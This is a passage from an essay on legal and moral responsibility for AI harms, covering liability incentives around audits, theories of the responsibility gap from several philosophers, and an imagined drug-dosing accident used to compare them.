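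The calculation is right, but the result comes from numbers that Restrepo and colleagues chose. When the text is mostly correct law, the average is close to (0.8, 0). Correct law then scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the falsehood scores about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A long enough run of correct law must therefore end in a falsehood. If the first number for the falsehood were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model would never write the falsehood in this example.

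The numbers also contradict one part of Restrepo and colleagues' explanation, the claim that the novel question is the main thing that destabilises the model. Before weighting, a piece of that question's content contributes −0.28 to the falsehood's score and −0.16 to correct law's, so it favours correct law. Without the novel question in the prompt, the falsehood appears sooner, after two pieces of correct law instead of six.

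Restrepo and colleagues call their model an intentional simplification. It has one attention head, while a real language model has many heads in many layers, and the researchers did not test the mechanism on a real model. The evidence for the familiar-name mechanism in Haiku is much better, because researchers tested it with experiments inside the network.

Their legal conclusion doesn't depend on the mechanism. Courts had punished lawyers for filing invented cases before this theory existed, and since 2024 several American bar associations have issued guidance on the risks of using AI. Anyone who has read that guidance can foresee that a chatbot may invent a case. If someone could calculate the threshold for a real model, developers could also foresee some particular fabrications. Under the Hand formula, they would then probably have to warn users or stop the model before it reached the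 threshold, since the burden of doing so would be very small.

### Reasons not to look

If knowing about a fault can make a company liable, its lawyers may advise it not to look for faults. Suppose a developer considers the audit that prevents only 10 per cent of failures. The law doesn't require this audit, so skipping it is not negligent. If she runs it and finds a serious fault that would cost $3 million to repair, she is in a worse position, because she must either pay for the repair or release a model she knows is dangerous, with an audit report that a claimant can show to a jury. In the United States she may also risk punitive damages, as Toyota did in the Bookout case.

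American patent law has discouraged companies from seeking knowledge that could increase their liability. Courts can triple the damages if a company infringed a patent knowingly, so lawyers have often advised engineers not to read other companies' patents.

It is unclear how strongly this affects AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unflattering findings about their own models, and companies have other reasons to find faults, such as keeping their customers. But a company may publish the results it is comfortable with and avoid the tests it fears, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

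The epistemic condition covers what a developer should have known as well as what she knew, which removes part of the incentive to stay ignorant. A developer who skips a test that any reasonable company would run is negligent whether or not she knows what it would have found. The incentive remains for new and unproven methods, which the law does not yet require and which interpretability researchers need companies to try.

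European product law gives companies less reason to stay ignorant of defects, because the development-risks defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. A company cannot use the defence if it refused to run a published test that would have revealed the defect. If one developer publishes a new way to find a fault, the others also lose the defence for that fault. The industry as a whole therefore has some reason not to pay for the research, since the defence survives only if nobody develops the method.

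### Making companies look

Strict liability without a development-risks defence would remove that reason. In the example with a $4 million expected loss, a strictly liable developer pays for accidents whether or not she could have known about the fault. She would buy the audit that prevents 60 per cent of failures, because it costs $1 million and saves her $2.4 million, and no court would have to decide whether skipping it was reasonable. She would still not buy the weaker audit. Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability for unforeseeable harm would act as a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development.

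Legislators could instead protect companies that test their systems for faults. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who comply with NIST's framework or another nationally recognised one. This rewards developers for running tests, but if it also protects a company that finds a serious fault and ignores it, victims don't benefit from what the test found. A narrower rule could stop claimants from using the mere fact that a company ran an unusual test as evidence against it, while still letting them show that it failed to act on the result. Similarly, American courts generally don't let a claimant use a safety improvement that a company made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it.

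If every developer of a powerful model had to let independent auditors examine it, none could gain an advantage by remaining ignorant. Under article 10 of the European directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred. If the audit counted as such a requirement, a company that skipped it would have to prove that its product was not defective.

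Bakman and colleagues' proof is a reason to let auditors see inside the model. Auditors would also need to be able to add tests as research advances, because a fixed list would give companies a new reason not to look for anything else. A large developer could easily pay $1 million for an audit, but a small one might have to abandon its model, so legislators would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify the cost.

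## Would the gap close if the opacity went?

If every developer ran such audits, and the audits became good enough to explain how a model works and predict how it will fail, no developer could claim not to know what kinds of failure to expect. Philosophers disagree about whether this would close the responsibility gap, partly because they disagree about what causes it.

An imaginary accident makes their positions easier to compare. A company sells hospitals software that recommends doses of a dangerous drug. The dose depends on the patient's weight, which patients write on an admission form in pounds or kilograms. About once in a million prescriptions, the software reads a weight in pounds as kilograms. The company's engineers have found the cause inside the model, but every change they have tried causes more errors than it prevents. Hospitals use the software for 10 million prescriptions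 a year, so it causes about 10 overdoses a year. Doctors working without it would cause about 200. The company explains all this in the software's manual.

Anna weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. The software recommends a dose for someone who weighs 154 kilograms, and the overdose injures her badly.

The company knew what kind of harm to expect and how often, though not that Anna would be one of the ten. Matthias's argument from ignorance therefore doesn't excuse the company, unless responsibility requires foreseeing each particular harm. But that doesn't settle who deserves blame, who owes Anna an answer, or who should pay for her treatment.

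### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum and colleagues argued in 2022 that a person who makes decisions with an AI system's advice often needs to know the reasons for that advice in order to be responsible. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, uses software to rank job applicants. It ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and sex, and Herbert turns her down on its advice. The software was officially accredited, so he isn't at fault for trusting it.

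Their argument depends on what Herbert knows about his own action. Someone who flips a switch and electrocutes her neighbour through an unforeseeable fault isn't responsible for the electrocution, because she knows only that she is turning on a light. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. If the software showed him that its advice was based on her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then check how it had rated similar applicants. If he followed its advice regardless, he would be to blame.

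The software's reasons matter most when its choices differ from Herbert's, and if they always agreed, the company wouldn't need both. Suppose Herbert had placed April among the best three applicants and the software had not. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary either way.

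Baum and colleagues doubt that blaming the software's makers instead would usually work. Too many people contribute to such a system, and often none of them could have foreseen the particular output. The system may also be the best that anyone could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong even though it sometimes fails. That last reason is unrelated to opacity and fits the dosing company well. On this view, Anna has nobody to blame even though the engineers understand their model, unless a doctor also approves each dose and can see the reasons for it. A doctor who reads "weight: 154 kg", looks at a patient of ordinary size and approves the dose anyway is at fault, but nobody is if a pump delivers the drug automatically. Baum and colleagues accept some such gaps, for example where a self-driving car is much safer than a human driver and leaves no time to hand over control.

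There is therefore a case for giving explanations at the moment of decision, as distinct from understanding the system in the laboratory. This works only if the person deciding can use the explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but an article in JOLT Digest argues that such laws rely on attention and technical insight that the overseer may not have. A doctor who approved 200 doses every working day would encounter the dosing error about once in 20 years. Few people stay alert for something so rare, and it seems harsh to blame her much for missing it.

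The explanation also has to be true. Baum and colleagues would accept an approximate one from a method such as LIME, which can miss the real reason for the advice. If it did, Herbert would wrongly think he knew why the software had rejected April, and would be less able to suspect the software than if he had been told nothing. Research on mechanisms could help by checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

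### Human minds are opaque too

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the epistemic and control conditions a "red herring". They point to psychological experiments suggesting that people have limited knowledge and control of their own behaviour. In one, participants voted for more central parties after subliminal exposure to a national flag. In another, words about helping others increased donations from socially minded participants. When people explain their choices, they often invent reasons without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate, but argue that responsibility theorists can't ignore them.

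People still hold one another responsible despite gaps in their knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant reason that if such gaps were enough to remove responsibility, it would be hard to make sense of holding anyone responsible, whether or not machines are involved. They conclude that these gaps can't be what is special about AI.

This argument conflates two kinds of ignorance. The experiments mostly concern ignorance of why one acted, while the opacity premise concerns ignorance of what one's action will lead to. A driver may not know that hunger made him impatient, yet still know that overtaking on a bend can kill someone. We blame him because he knew the danger. A developer who can't foresee what her model will do lacks that kind of knowledge, so the opacity of human minds doesn't show that her ignorance is irrelevant.

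Their positive proposal doesn't depend on that comparison. They draw on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that blame is justified because it helps people become more responsible. If you reproach a careless friend, he takes more care next time because he minds what you think of him. Blame works this way only between people who can affect each other. Software doesn't mind being blamed, and the people who build and run it often work in organisations that keep them away from anyone it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. They imagine a self-driving vehicle that ploughs through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. Fining the company without blaming anyone in particular would not satisfy the victims or restore public trust.

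Better interpretability would do little about the distance between developers and the people their products injure. The dosing company's engineers may understand Anna's overdose completely and never hear from her, because her complaint goes to a claims department. The same distance can exist without AI, as AECL's staff were just as far removed from the patients the Therac-25 burned. A company could narrow it without any new science by giving a named manager the power to withdraw the product and requiring that manager to meet the people it injures.

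### The lorry driver's answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but most people would be appalled if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the child's parents have a right to an answer from the driver.

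Under Kiener's rule, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Lorry drivers, for example, have an obligation to avoid hitting people. Kiener supports the rule with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't vanish when someone fails to act on it. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, failing that, make it up to them or apologise. The driver can't undo the death, so the next best thing includes acknowledging his part in it and assuring the parents that he took care. He owes them this even if they already know that he did.

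The answer can be short and doesn't require a detailed account of the causes, so opacity doesn't prevent this type of responsibility. A developer who can't explain her network can still say what she did to make it safe.

Kiener applies the rule to Carol, who designs software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns one. The software speeds up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally misclassifies a brief gap in fog as a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Under the rule, both Carol and Dan must answer for it. More contributors wouldn't excuse either of them, though a larger contribution may mean a stronger obligation to answer.

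Understanding the machine still helps to show who must answer. In another of Kiener's examples, a fault in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. If it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan has to answer, because Carol's fault never took effect. An investigator can tell whose fault took effect only by tracing what happened inside the car.

In Anna's case, the engineers, the managers who released the software and the hospital staff who installed it would all be answerable. Kiener admits that this is a problem, because nobody can question everyone who worked on a large system, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone suitable could volunteer, and others could then hold that person answerable without injustice. That may work when a company acts in good faith, but a less scrupulous one might put forward its most junior engineer.

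A critic can also say that the gap was always about blame, and that Kiener has filled it with something else. Kiener replies that anyone who still sees a gap must explain why blame would be needed once people had a fair system for demanding answers. If the answers reveal a fault, blame can follow. His reply seems sufficient for a company that did all it could, but it relies on the inquiry finding faults where they exist, which is harder if only the company can read the model.

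### Accidents without blame

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which a machine's autonomy means that nobody can fairly be blamed for what it did. He imagines an engineer who launches a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict. She does nothing to reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame for her carelessness, however independently the vehicle acted.

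People who believe in the responsibility gap must either claim that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, which is hard to believe, or accept that it excuses only people who took proper care. If they accept the second, they have to explain what it excuses those people from, since careful people aren't usually to blame for accidents with ordinary machines either.

Königs also doubts that a gap would do much damage if it existed. Developers would still have an incentive to take care if carelessness remained blameworthy, though many writers fear that they will become careless if they escape blame, compensation claims and punishment. He adds that a person may have a moral duty to compensate someone without being to blame, so victims needn't go uncompensated when no one is at fault.

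On his definition, Anna's overdose involves no responsibility gap. If nobody is to blame, that is because everyone took care, as when a well-made brake fails, though the company may still owe Anna money.

His argument about incentives assumes that people can tell careful developers from careless ones. With an opaque model they may not be able to, so a careless company can present its accident as bad luck and avoid blame, even if the opacity doesn't excuse it. Understanding the model better would make that harder.

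Königs rejects another definition, by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, that would count Anna's case differently. On Himmelreich's account, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a person who had done the same thing would have been. A doctor who took pounds for kilograms would probably be negligent. When software replaces her, about 190 fewer patients a year suffer overdoses, but the ten who still suffer them no longer have anyone to blame. Königs objects that it is unclear which doctor we should imagine, because one might misread a form through carelessness and another because somebody had smudged it. That is a fair point about the definition, but most such mistakes by doctors are careless, and explaining the model would not give the ten patients someone to blame.

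Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes filling a gap only if the harm is more than trivial and addressing it can achieve something we want from responsibility. A particular person must also have reason to step in, and there must be no other way to achieve the same good. Anna's injury is serious, and the company's head could apologise to her and take charge of preventing the next overdose. If the hospital had already done both, Da Silva's test might not require anything more.

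### Weapons that choose their targets

Robert Sparrow gave another reason for a gap in 2007, when he argued against weapons that select their own targets. His argument rests on autonomy more than on opacity. Such a weapon acts on its own to a significant degree, so its actions are no longer simply those of its programmer or the officer who sent it. But the weapon can't be responsible either, because, as *Instrumental Robots* describes the common assumption, only moral agents can be responsible and current machines aren't moral agents. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

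How much a forecast would help depends on what autonomy means. If it means only that nobody approves each shot, a forecast helps a lot. An officer who knows that a weapon attacks civilians once in a million missions, and sends it anyway, has chosen to take that risk. If autonomy means that the machine makes its own choices, as an adult does, predicting those choices doesn't make the officer responsible for them. A mother may know exactly what her grown son will do with his wages without being responsible for it. But this comparison gives the officer little protection, because a machine that isn't a moral agent can't answer for itself as the son can.

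Sparrow also thinks that using an autonomous weapon to kill people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. Königs replies that sparing lives matters more than sending a respectful message, and that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or holding a minute's silence. Monuments would be little consolation if the army kept using the weapon. His stronger point is that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. That might favour the weapon if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. An officer can also accept responsibility for the decision to use it, and this would meet much of Sparrow's demand.

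Courts can avoid asking what a machine really chooses. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper by Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt University and John Nay of Stanford, who note that judges have always inferred intent from conduct rather than by looking inside a defendant's mind, and that they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind it. This helps courts decide who pays, but attributing a machine's conduct to an officer doesn't make him blameworthy.

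### Many hands

Philosophers had named a similar difficulty, the problem of many hands, before learning machines were common. It arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. There may be a guilty person whom nobody can identify, or each contribution may have been innocent and only the combination harmful. Companies can also use the confusion to protect themselves.

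*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI raises no new problem here, because the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. If so, better interpretability would help identify a guilty contributor, but there would be none to find if every contribution was innocent.

Hilbert proposes a way to search through the contributions. According to The Brighter Side of News, he divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers and asks of each whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. Applied to Anna's overdose, the search might go like this.

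| Layer | What an investigator would ask about the overdose |
|---|---|
| Objective | Did the company reward the model for being right on average, even if its rare errors were dangerous ones? |
| Training | Did the training data include enough forms in pounds? |
| Deployment | Why did the hospital's form allow two units, and did anyone check unusual doses? |
| Use | Did someone enter the weight without its unit? |
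| Care after release | What did the company do after the first overdose? |

An accident that looks blameless when we examine only the model can still be someone's fault because of how the model was deployed. The engineers couldn't repair the model without making it worse, but the hospital could have printed a form that accepted only kilograms. If its managers had read the manual and kept the old form, they were careless. The company may also have been careless if it never recommended the change.

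Hilbert identifies four obstacles to enforcing this. Several companies may have shaped the system, outsiders may be unable to get evidence from inside it, later changes may alter its behaviour, and lawsuits take years while the system stays in use. Interpretability would mainly help outsiders get evidence. Hilbert would also let courts presume carelessness when foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company can show it took adequate care.

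Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, reach a conclusion about the law that is close to Kiener's. No participant has complete control or a complete overview, but many have some, so their responsibilities overlap. The law could assume that each of them is liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. It could also recognise partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. A nurse who noticed the two units on the form could have met such a duty by sending an email.

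### Explanations that shift the blame

Explanations can also move blame to the wrong place. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) discuss systems that explain a decision after making it. People blame someone partly for their reasons for acting, so a system that gives reasons may look like something they can blame, which could lead them to overlook its developers.

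The person affected by the decision may also get the blame. If a bank's software tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with more collateral, the refusal can seem to be her own doing, even though she may have no way to get more. Developers choose which facts an explanation mentions, so they can steer attention away from themselves. After the overdose, the dosing software might accurately report that it had used "the weight you entered: 154", which would make the accident look like Anna's fault.

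Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They did not test whether adding explanations increases this blame, but infer that it does from studies showing that people blame an agent more if it seems to have acted intentionally or to have been able to prevent the harm. The inference is plausible but unproven. It also concerns whom people blame rather than who deserves blame, though public opinion can influence the law.

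Their preferred remedy is a different kind of transparency, in which developers build systems that people can follow from the start instead of opaque ones that produce explanations afterwards. Where an explanation is necessary, they want developers to test it on the people who will receive it. An engineer's account of a mechanism, written for investigators, poses less of this danger than a one-sentence explanation shown to a patient.

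### Who would know?

A laboratory that understands its model has foresight, but a hospital using the model doesn't gain that foresight until someone shares it, and the patient may never hear of it. In *LLM Accountability*, Percy and Garcez suggest that companies building products on the most advanced models already understand them less than the models' owners do. Better interpretability could widen this difference in understanding between laboratories and everyone else.

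California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. According to Mondaq, it applies even to a company that could see little of how the model works. Because foreseeability still matters, such a company has a reason to demand documentation from its supplier, though it may also have a reason not to read it closely.

The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act "benighting" if it culpably leaves a person less able to know what she is doing. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies this idea to hospitals that adopt opaque software, but adds that refusing the software means relying on fallible doctors, so a hospital will be ignorant of something either way. If a readable system that worked as well were available, a hospital that bought the opaque one would have a much weaker excuse.

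A company's knowledge of its algorithm's errors may do little to help the people affected. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe an American lawsuit that families of dead patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, knew that 90 per cent of the denials were wrong, and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage. If the families are right, the insurer could foresee the harm, and its knowledge made its conduct worse.

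What each party knew also changes the verdict on Anna's overdose. The table combines Kiener's rule about answering with ordinary ideas about fault.

| What happened before the overdose | Who is blameworthy? | Who must answer? | Who should pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company warned the hospital, and both took every reasonable precaution | Nobody | The company and the hospital | The company, without any finding of fault |
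| The company knew of the error and kept quiet | Those at the company who withheld the warning | The company and the hospital | The company |
| The company gave a clear warning, but the hospital kept its old form | The hospital's managers | The company and the hospital | Mainly the hospital |
| A doctor saw the wrong weight and approved the dose | The doctor, but less so if the hospital gave her no time to check | The company, the hospital and the doctor | The hospital, perhaps with the company |

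The payment in the top row is the most open to dispute. Under American negligence law, as Noema explains, a careful developer would probably owe nothing, though strict liability could make it pay. The moral case for payment is that the company profits from the software and can spread the cost, which makes payment fair even if nobody is guilty. If each overdose does $2 million of damage, compensating all ten patients would cost $20 million a year, or $2 per prescription.

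Money comes after the injury, though, and knowledge could have helped Anna before it. Telling her to write her weight in kilograms would have helped, but telling her that the software fails once in a million times would not, because she couldn't have known that her case would be the one that failed.
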